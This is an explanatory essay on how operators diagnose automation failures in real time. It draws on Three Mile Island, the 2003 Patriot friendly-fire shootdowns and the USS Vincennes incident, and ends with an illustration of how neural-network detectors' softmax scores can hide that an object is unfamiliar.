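# Real-time diagnosis of neural-network failures by weapon operators

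## Three Mile Island and accidents that operators cannot understand

Many weapons now rely on software to find, label or track targets. Some of that software consists of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights tuned on large sets of examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. When a network gets a target wrong during use, the last chance to catch the mistake often lies with the operator, the person or crew supervising the system at the console. Real-time diagnosis is the operator's job of noticing that the system is in error and identifying what is wrong while there is still time to change the outcome. Operators may have only seconds to do this, whereas developers, testers and accident investigators can take weeks to diagnose a failure and can run the case again.

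In what engineers call supervisory control, or on-the-loop control, a machine runs a process while a person monitors it and intervenes if needed. The arrangement is older than neural networks and is not limited to weapons. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and control-room crews supervise chemical plants and power stations. One of the most closely studied failures of supervisory control happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), argued from it that in some systems operators cannot understand an accident while it is happening, and that better training and equipment will not change this. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a panel of twelve chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, had already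 examined the accident and listed many things to fix.

### What the crew saw

The reactor at Unit 2 heated high-pressure water, the coolant, which carried the heat to steam generators. There it boiled a separate supply of water, and the steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of water with steam above it, kept the coolant's pressure steady, and a relief valve on top could open to release excess pressure. The core needs coolant even after the nuclear reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat. No gauge showed how much water covered the core, so the crew inferred it, mostly from the water level in the pressurizer.

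A little after 4:00 a.m. the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped, probably because a leaking valve had let water into an air line that controlled other valves. Automatic systems shut down the turbine, opened the relief valve as the pressure rose, and, after eight seconds, dropped the control rods into the core, ending the chain reaction. Thirteen seconds in, with the pressure falling again, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and coolant drained out through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

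When the panel light for this valve went off, the crew concluded that the valve had shut. The President's Commission found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had moved. The plant had added the light only after an earlier failure of the same valve, a step Perrow calls "parsimonious."

About two minutes in, low pressure triggered the emergency injection pumps, which pour roughly 1,000 gallons a minute into the system. The water level in the pressurizer was also climbing. Operators learn to avoid letting the pressurizer fill to the top ("going solid") because it makes the pressure hard to control and can damage the plant. The crew wrongly concluded that the system had too much water, and within minutes they cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute after the cut, the coolant reached its boiling point, and steam forming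 in the reactor began to push water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rose while the reactor lost water. The panel showed pressure and temperature but had no direct indication that the two readings together meant steam.

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that even on ordinary days the control room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale. The printer that logged the alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed. Craig Faust, one of the two control-room operators, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

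Several signs pointed to the leak, but each had an innocent explanation. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe usually ran hot. The crew remembered a reading of around 230°F; the recorded data reached 285°F, and Perrow suspects that they misread the indicator because the higher number did not fit what they believed. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water in the containment building's sump. Shortly after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew switched them off to protect them, which ended the forced flow of coolant through the core. The crew also had a second fault to deal with. Eight minutes into the accident, someone found that two valves on the emergency water supply to the steam generators were closed. A yellow maintenance tag had been hiding one of the two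 warning lights. The closed valves made no real difference to the outcome, but they distracted the crew at a critical time.

At 6:22 somebody closed a backup valve and the leak stopped. The testimony leaves unclear whose idea this was. Edward Frederick, the other control-room operator, testified that a supervisor coming on for the next shift had suggested closing the valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. A representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had asked about the same valve on a conference call shortly after 6:00. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, credits the insight of someone who arrived some two hours into the accident, and the usual account likewise credits a newcomer who did not share the crew's assumptions. But the crew did not restore full injection for almost another hour, which suggests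 that nobody in the room had understood that the reactor was short of water. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was uncovered. Over half of it eventually melted, though most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant and the President's Commission expected a negligible effect on physical health.

### Perrow's argument

Perrow claims that a certain class of accident is incomprehensible when it occurs, and that operators therefore "usually assume something else is happening, something that they understand", and act on that. This is a much stronger claim than that the crew was unlucky or the panel was bad.

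Perrow starts from the familiar point that every part of a system can fail, including the people and the procedures, so designers add backups, buffers and alarms. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody planned for. The resulting readings match no pattern the crew has learned, so the crew fits them to the nearest familiar one and discounts the readings that don't fit. Perrow insists that this is reasonable, because instruments do fail, and several were failing at Three Mile Island. Later that day the pressure jumped so sharply that a safeguard system came on automatically, and an operator testified that the crew dismissed the spike as a probable instrument malfunction. One supervisor said they knew they were facing something unusual, but that each decision they made "was based on something we knew about".

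Perrow is therefore suspicious of the phrase "operator error". He says most such judgments count as errors only in retrospect, once investigators have worked out the logic of the accident. Nobody investigates or credits operators who break a rule and succeed.

The 1981 article combines two properties that Perrow later separated in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He calls a system interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that are not visible or not immediately understandable. He calls it tightly coupled when it has so little slack that one event forces the next before anyone can intervene. *Accidents, Normal* charts systems by their interactions, from linear to complex, and their coupling, from loose to tight. It places the systems most prone to the accidents he describes in the corner where interactions are complex and coupling is tight.

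Perrow's examples show why he classifies systems by both complexity and coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so its failure may be disastrous, but everyone can see what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its courses, teachers and deans affect each other in unexpected ways, but this hardly matters because there is time to find a substitute or reverse a decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island the tight coupling came partly from the plant's Babcock & Wilcox design. Perrow reports that the steam generators in such plants could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in reactors of other makes.

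He lists the features that produce each property. Tight coupling comes from processes that cannot wait, steps that must follow a fixed order, and a single method for reaching the goal. Complexity comes from feedback loops, interacting controls, and common-mode connections, where one component serves several functions and its failure disables all of them. His complexity list also includes "indirect information" and "limited understanding", which directly affect operators.

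From this Perrow derives two kinds of accident. A component failure accident traces back to one failed part or a foreseeable chain, and better maintenance or design could have prevented it. A system accident, which he also calls a normal accident, comes from several failures interacting unexpectedly. "Normal" here does not mean frequent. It means that the possibility is built into the system. He counts Three Mile Island as a system accident with four failures behind it, three of which had happened before and any of which the crew could have handled alone. (The fourth was a newly installed safety device, presumably the valve light.)

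The theory has included weapons from the beginning. *Accidents, Normal* lists weapon systems alongside nuclear plants and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and the chart includes military early warning. The entry also draws on Scott Snook's study of two US fighters that shot down two friendly helicopters in clear weather, after flying past them once to look. Snook attributed the deaths to many small mistakes, faulty mental models, and organizations that did not work well together.

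Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should be in charge, which applies to weapon crews as much as to reactor crews. A tightly coupled system needs central control and fixed responses because nobody has time to deliberate, but a complex system needs to give discretion to the people closest to the equipment, because only they have a chance of understanding an odd combination of small faults. A system with both properties needs both arrangements at once, and Perrow knew of no good way to provide them without redesigning the system.

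Perrow concedes that system accidents are rare and that the famous disasters after 1984 (the Challenger space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez) were not among them. People made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. He also allows that nuclear plants might in time become highly reliable. His theory therefore describes a kind of accident that can happen in some systems, but it gives little help in estimating how often.

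### The President's Commission

The President's Commission concluded that operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. If the crew had left the injection pumps running, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open. But the commissioners thought "operator error" was a poor explanation, so they investigated what had confused the operators.

The Commission found four main problems. Operator training was "greatly deficient" because it covered normal operation but did not give even senior operators the depth of understanding needed to handle an unfamiliar accident. The written procedures for this kind of leak were confusing enough that a crew could read them as recommending the wrong action. Lessons from earlier incidents had not reached the people who needed them. The control room might have been adequate for normal operation but was seriously deficient in an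 accident.

All four stemmed from how regulators and industry thought about serious accidents. They had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which happens too fast for people to handle, so designers had put great care into the automatic equipment that would respond. A small leak develops slowly and depends on operators to respond, and designers had done very little to help them. Licensing reviews and training both covered only one failure at a time. Before the accident, the simulator on which the operators practised could not reproduce the conditions they met that morning.

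Some commissioners wanted to modernize the control room completely, but all agreed that "relatively few and not very expensive improvements" would have made the accident much easier to manage. These might have included a light wired to the valve's actual position, a warning that the coolant had reached boiling point, and some ranking of the alarms.

The Commission's best evidence is that the accident had nearly happened before. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection of cooling water. The plant was running at only 9 percent of its power, and the crew shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote a memorandum, 13 months before Three Mile Island, urging that operators receive clear instructions about this, but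 no instructions went out. An engineer at another utility had separately worked out why the level could rise while the pressure fell. Since people had described the accident on paper a year in advance, it is hard to call it incomprehensible.

Perrow had an answer to this, and it is better than it first sounds. Utilities sent the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and the one that mattered looked like the rest until afterwards. The memorandum stalled because the company's own experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer, the very thing that worried the crew at Three Mile Island. After the accident those experts changed their minds and issued the new instructions. Within months, by Perrow's account, the instructions proved dangerous when operators followed them at another plant, and the company revised them back toward the old ones. A rule that saves the core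 in one kind of leak does harm in another, and the crew has to know which kind it is facing before the rule is any use. (Emergency procedures written after 1979 try to get around this by starting from symptoms and not from a named accident.)

The Commission ended its account of the causes by saying that, given the deficiencies it had listed, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". Perrow's entry, by contrast, holds that an accident was inevitable even if everyone at the plant had tried hard.

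### Built in, or badly displayed?

The two accounts leave open whether the operators' incomprehension is built into the system or is a fault of displays and training. If Perrow is right, new screens will help with the failures that somebody foresaw but do little for the rest. They might also make things worse, since each added safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others. On the Commission's account, when a crew fails to understand its machine, the console is usually badly designed, and ordinary engineering can fix it.

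The positions are closer than their tone suggests. Perrow lists "indirect information" among the things that make a system complex, and the valve light is a clear example. Wiring the light to the valve instead of the signal would make the information direct. Some of what he counts as structure is therefore a display problem, and a better console would make the system a little less complex by his own definition. It would not remove all of the complexity, though. Perrow mentions that a manufacturer's official was reluctant to add a gauge for the water level in the core because it would have increased other problems.

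Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, raise a different objection to Perrow. They argue that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and that it is among the least effective. They accept that backups add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen the coupling, or fit interlocks that make a dangerous action impossible. They do not always need to foresee the accident, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing every way it might sink. This takes some of the burden off the operator, since a crew that can contain a failure does not have to understand it. However, tightly coupled, complex designs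 exist because they are fast and efficient, and a slower weapon may no longer serve its purpose.

One accident cannot show which of these views is right. Researchers can get closer to an answer through experiments in which they give operators a better display and count how many more failures the operators catch.

### Four steps

During an accident, an operator must notice the problem, identify it, choose an action, and act in time. A crew can do one of these well and fail at another.

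The crew at Three Mile Island knew immediately that something was wrong because alarms were going off. For hours, however, they did not realize that they had misunderstood the plant's condition, and no alarm existed for that mistake. This distinction matters for any system that can fail while all its indicators look normal.

The crew's decisive failure was in identifying the fault, the step that Perrow's theory is about. They had several of the right readings but explained each one separately. Their actions were sensible for the accident they thought they were having. Leaving the automatic injection alone would have been enough, and it required no diagnosis. In Frederick's second version of how the backup valve came to be closed, the crew had run out of other ideas, so that would also be a correct action without a diagnosis.

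The last step, acting in time, was physically easy. Closing the backup valve stopped the leak at once, and the crew could have done it in the first minute. They had more than two hours before the damage became severe. Crews of the Patriot air-defence missile system have had to decide in seconds, so a correct diagnosis can easily come too late to act on.

Two standard terms describe how a supervisor's trust in a machine can go wrong. Automation bias means following a machine's output, or failing to act without its prompt, when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it is right. The crew at Three Mile Island did something close to both within a few minutes: they believed a misleading light, and they overrode an injection system that was doing what the reactor needed. Neither label fits perfectly. They cut the injection because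 their training had taught them to watch the pressurizer, and distrust of the machine had little to do with it. Still, telling them to trust the automation more, or less, would not have saved the core, because they needed to know which of the two signals to believe and could not tell from the panel.

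## How Patriot and Aegis crews misread automation without neural networks

Air-defence crews have had minutes or less to work out which instrument to believe, compared with hours for the crew at Three Mile Island. In 1988 the crew of a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis combat system shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British jet and an American one. The three shootdowns killed 293 people. No neural network was involved, and engineers had written the rules in both systems by hand, so anyone with the documents and enough time could work out why the software had labelled a target as it did. If crews struggled to diagnose errors in this software, neural networks cannot fully explain any trouble they have now.

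### An automatic mode from another weapon

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where a small crew watches tracks, the moving symbols for objects the radar has detected. Software sorts each track into a class such as aircraft or ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorizes a shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

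John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recounts a contractor's engineer telling him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early US defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. His team's early studies suggested the same problem, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

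The Army changed its mind about automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. Crews had switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to run the engagement by hand. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was impressed and kept relying on the mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper urging caution, but it had no effect.

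He also complains that Patriot's automatic mode had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the engagement logic as it ran. A supervisor who doubted one track could do little except stop the shot.

### The Tornado

On March 22, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, and therefore as a threat to the battery. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the criteria for this classification were broad and that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

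Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). According to The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New in Modern Air Warfare*, the battery queried this track, but the Tornado's transponder had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power loss and that the equipment had seemed normal to the Tornado's crew.

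The console showed a missile heading for the battery, and the crew believed it because nothing prompted them to doubt it. The obvious check, an IFF query, supported the wrong label because the jet had not answered and a missile would not have either. To identify the error, the crew would have needed to know that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a jet. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), which takes the point from the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, testers had already found this fault, but nobody had corrected it or included it in operator training. Choosing the right action was also hard, because the crew had about a minute and holding fire against a real missile could have killed them.

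The crew could have caught the mistake most easily with information from outside the battery. The Tornado was flying with a group of coalition aircraft, and a crew in full contact with its headquarters might have learned that friendly jets were returning. This battery was operating on its own because its communications equipment was unavailable. The UK Ministry of Defence listed this autonomous operation among the contributory factors, along with firing doctrine, crew training and Patriot's IFF procedures. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

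### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says the commanders apparently wanted a second look before any engagement.

In early April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The tactical director, who ran the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, which guides its final approach, had no ballistic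 missile to find and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

This time there were two errors to diagnose, a false track, which a second sensor might have exposed, and a mistake about the battalion's own equipment. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic or forgot it in the rush, so the order "ready" had the effect of "fire". A clear display at battalion headquarters of each battery's mode, and of what the order would set off, would have dealt with the second error but not the first. The safeguard contributed to the mistake by letting everyone feel that the system was on hold, which is the sort of interaction Perrow had in mind when he warned that safety devices add to complexity.

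A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, so the crew still had one chance to stop the shot after launch. An Army board of inquiry found that the evidence available at the time was sufficient to abort, and recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer's reprimand. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18. It is hard to disagree with him about the reprimand, because the director would have had to notice that an unintended shot was under way, doubt a missile warning, and abort, all within the interceptor's flight time.

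The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews facing a ballistic missile often have no time to ask. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

### Why the crews believed the console

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane worried that operators did not take in what their displays showed and had an "absolute trust in automation", according to *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006). Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and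 autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

Some of the trouble came from supervisory control itself. People cannot stay alert for long while nothing unusual happens. Supervisors who have left the moment-to-moment work to a machine are also slower to detect a problem and need longer to work out what is happening before they can act, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Over months and years, they may also lose the skill of running an engagement by hand. Hawley and colleagues describe the result as a catch-22, in which designers automate a task because they think the machine does it better, then leave a person to decide when the machine is wrong.

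The Army had made this worse after 1991 by using less experienced crews and training them less. The remaining training was largely what the Army's own board of inquiry criticized as "rote drills", and crews qualified by carrying out the procedures correctly. Hawley remarks that such operators are brittle like the algorithms, since both do well only on cases they have been prepared for. Drills teach crews how to respond to a label, but the crew that shot down the Tornado needed to question whether the label was right.

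He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control. After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to the engagement process and began teaching crews to question its classifications. But in later operational tests of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when operators met unexpected situations they had not trained for.

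Hawley is not a neutral witness. He had predicted this kind of accident in 1992, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that his old paper had foretold everything. His evidence comes from interviews, documents and observation, with no controlled comparison between crews who had trained differently. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, separately reached similar conclusions. In its report summary (Defense Science Board, 2005), it concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have had more say in choosing targets. According to SpaceNews, the board also found that the combat identification systems had performed poorly and that the Army could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors on the battlefield. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board wrote that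 the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise", since it had already appeared in training exercises. The board could not understand why nobody had pushed through a fix.

The two criticisms suggest different remedies. More human involvement would not have saved the Tornado if the people involved had received only the information the software had. The Patriot crew needed another source of information more than another decision to make. The board also urged training on confusing scenarios that included events crews had not been briefed on, which is closer to what the crews lacked.

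The same board called Patriot a "substantial success". Its summary credited the system with apparently shooting down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, so a crew that believed every label would have been right about nine times in 11. Crews could learn to trust a system with that record, but it was wrong often enough to make that trust dangerous. Hawley also accepts that some attacks require the automatic mode, because a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm a crew that checked each track.

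### USS Vincennes

In the Aegis case, by contrast, the crew misread correct data. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served as a military airfield. The crew decided that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them, although the computer had the correct altitude throughout. Just over seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner, two missiles destroyed it, killing all 290 people aboard.

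Accounts of what Aegis showed vary, partly because the crew's version came out first. The initial Pentagon statement described Iran Air Flight 655 as diving and outside its air corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later listed these and other errors. The best evidence is the ship's data tapes, which analysts read second by second for Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team. According to Fogarty (1988), *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, the tapes recorded what the computer held on each track and what many of the operators had selected, but could not show what the captain and two of his senior officers had called up on their consoles.

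The crew had three separate sources of information about an aircraft. An operator who selected a track on a console got a small text readout of its course, speed, range and altitude, and any IFF code the system had matched to it. For the airliner, this readout would have shown a steadily rising altitude and a single code, 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Four large screens showed the captain and his senior officers a flat map with symbols and short labels, but could not show altitude in real time. The F-14 identification came from the third source, a separate IFF box with its own settings.

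The box listened for replies from one patch of sky at a time. When an operator selected the airliner on take-off, the box began listening around Bandar Abbas. The operator had to move the listening area by hand, and it stayed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. During that time the box displayed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at the airfield, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried the signal to the ship. (The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* names an F-14 as the most likely source, while Fogarty left three aircraft types possible.) The operator announced an F-14, and another crew member typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen, the most prominent display in the room, where the mistaken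 label remained.

Aegis had not made this identification. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. The same screen also showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line, slightly off centre, so an aircraft well inside the corridor, as this one was, could look as if it had strayed.

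The second error concerned altitude, and investigators have had more trouble explaining it. The reports reaching the captain were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, when the operator who coordinated the air picture began calling out that it was descending. The table compares what the computer recorded, according to Fogarty, with what members of the crew later remembered.

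| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the computer (feet) | Altitude crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10,000, rising | 9,000; one operator recalled that a descent had already begun |
| 15 | 11,000, rising | 11,000; another operator recalled 7,700 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950, rising | 10,000 and falling; another operator recalled 7,800 |

Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that they were probably remembering the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as the wreck fell towards the sea. That explains some of the memories, but it cannot explain reports that the airliner was descending before the launch.

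Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the operator, once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought that the operator might have read out the distance, which was falling, and that others took it for altitude. Ding raises a third possibility, from a later reconstruction, but does not rank it above the mix-up of distance and altitude. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 when the ships pooled their data. Aegis later matched 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who called up the old number would have seen a different aircraft descending.

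The official findings seem to reject this reconstruction because Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, but he ruled out only that two aircraft had shared the number 4131 at once. His timeline records an operator selecting 4474 in the last minutes before launch, when that number belonged to something 110 miles away travelling at 448 knots. Another operator remembered the supposed F-14 at 445 knots, while the airliner never went much above 385. This evidence fits the reconstruction but doesn't prove it. If the reconstruction is right, the operators may have read their consoles correctly but been looking at the wrong aircraft.

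At least one officer on the ship noticed the problem and told the captain that the contact might be a commercial airliner. The captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had the same aircraft on its radar. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat, though partly because of where it would pass his ship and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his operators took it for a regular airliner and said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

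On the Vincennes, the officer who advised the captain on air threats could have confirmed the altitude on a readout in front of him, but he did not check it because he trusted the people shouting the reports. The captain's display showed the small boats. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and during that time a gun jammed and the ship heeled so sharply that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

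Crowe thought the right diagnosis probably would not have saved the airliner. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact closing on the ship and ignoring every warning, and he thought the captain would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that a captain who had relied on the computer's data alone might not have fired. He also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft means no harm, which makes Crist's view more plausible. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at putting altitude on the large screens and at making the IFF box follow the selected track automatically.

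### Ding's objection

All three shootdowns look like what Perrow calls "normal accidents," and Hawley says the Patriot ones must count as such. Ding disagrees, arguing that the decisive mistakes came years earlier, when contractors developed the software with very little input from the people who would use it.

Ding criticizes the "waterfall" method, in which developers fix the requirements first and then design, build, test and deliver in strict order. Operators first use the product near the end, when it is too late to change much. He argues that this leads to accidents because developers produce confusing displays, miss hazards that ordinary use would reveal, and leave known faults alone when fixing them has become too expensive.

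Ding has strong evidence on Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, wanted the console to indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. Without the indicator, operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe also remembers that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. His recollections date from after the shootdown, which weakens them as evidence, but Ding also draws on Congress's General Accounting Office, which had finished its interviews on Aegis testing months before the shootdown. It found that test crews could often guess the direction and timing of a simulated attack.

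The Tornado shootdown also fits Ding's argument. Testers knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and pilots knew that its radars kept locking on to them. Ding argues that better training could have helped only to a limited extent, because operators had neither the time nor the information to overrule the software.

Ding concedes more on the F/A-18, accepting that developers would have struggled to foresee the interaction between radars that produced the ghost track. He could also have conceded that no requirements document could have covered the standby rule on which the order to fire depended. Commanders made up that rule in the field after the Tornado shootdown, although a less all-or-nothing automatic mode would have made it unnecessary.

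Hawley agrees with much of this. He also criticizes the "irreversible waterfall", and Ding quotes him for support. They disagree about whether better development would eliminate this kind of accident or only make it rarer. Perrow's theory is also compatible with people knowing about the faults beforehand, since three of the four failures he describes at Three Mile Island had happened before. Someone who knew about the wide missile criteria could still have failed to foresee that they would combine with a dead transponder and a battery without communications on the same night.

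Patriot's history is also evidence against part of Ding's explanation. The Army received the warning about the automatic mode early and acted on it in 1984, but it abandoned its own rule after 1991 because the mode had apparently worked. More consultation during development would not have prevented that. A new generation of officers could easily repeat the mistake after an apparent success, even with software that operators had helped to design.

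Ding's positive example is the planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. A US Air Force team called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles with its users, and when the number of flights overloaded it, the team repaired it within 12 hours. He admits that this was one mission and that a mistake there would have done far less harm than a mistaken shot. The engineers also had half a day to diagnose the fault. The later Patriot tests are more telling evidence for weapons, because crews made the old kinds of error even after the Army had revised the software and training in response to the 2003 shootdowns. User feedback had fixed some of the failures that crews had already met, but they faced new ones in the off-script events.

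## What an operator sees when a neural network misperceives a target

Patriot's overly broad missile criteria were written down, but a neural network has no such criteria to look up. A developer could read all of its weights without learning which trucks it will mistake for missile launchers. Both kinds of failure look much the same to the operator, who sees a symbol with a wrong label. Real-time diagnosis depends on how much of the sensor's evidence reaches the screen.

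### From image to label

A detector is software that finds and labels objects in an image. In aided target recognition, the detector marks possible targets and a person decides what to do about them.

A camera delivers each frame as a grid of numbers, one or more per pixel. The network passes the grid through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before it according to the weights. Early layers respond to small local patterns such as edges, and deeper layers respond to larger arrangements, such as a row of wheels under a long box. These responses are the network's features, and nobody specifies them. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels the example images correctly, and the network ends up with whatever features achieve that.

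The detector produces candidate boxes from the features, usually about 1,000 per image (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025, *FindMeIfYouCan*). For each box, it computes a raw number, or logit, for every class on a list the developers drew up before training. A function called softmax turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The highest score becomes the box's confidence score, and its class becomes the label. The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold, which developers usually set at the value that works best on familiar objects. If several boxes cover one object, the software keeps the one with the highest score. The console draws the boxes that remain.

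The operator sees a few boxes, each with a label and perhaps a confidence score. The display normally omits the runner-up labels, the boxes that fell just below the threshold, and the logits.

Some of the evidence that an object is unfamiliar disappears even earlier, before the detector produces a label. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) tested a standard detector trained on 20 everyday classes. They measured, layer by layer, how often a familiar object looked more familiar than an out-of-distribution one, meaning one unlike the training data. Guessing would score 50 percent. The last general-purpose layer scored 93 percent after a correction for box size. The score fell as low as 60 percent in the later layers, which serve only to tell the 20 classes apart, and was 77 percent at the logits, the raw class scores. Their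 explanation is that telling known classes apart does not require preserving what makes an unknown object different.

### A crane truck at 0.95

An invented example shows what softmax does to the rest. Suppose a detector has three classes, launcher, truck and bus, and a real missile launcher comes into view. The logits are 6, 2 and 1. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the score for launcher is

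e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) = 403.4 / 413.5 ≈ 0.98

Next, a crane truck drives past with its boom folded along a heavy chassis. The training images contained no cranes, and all three logits are lower, at 4.5, 1 and 0.5.

| Class | Logit, real launcher | Score, real launcher | Logit, crane truck | Score, crane truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 6 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| Truck | 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.03 |
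| Bus | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The launcher term has dropped from 403 to 90 before the division, but the score after division doesn't reflect this drop because the other terms have shrunk too. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the score would still be 0.95 if all three of the crane's logits were lower by another 6.

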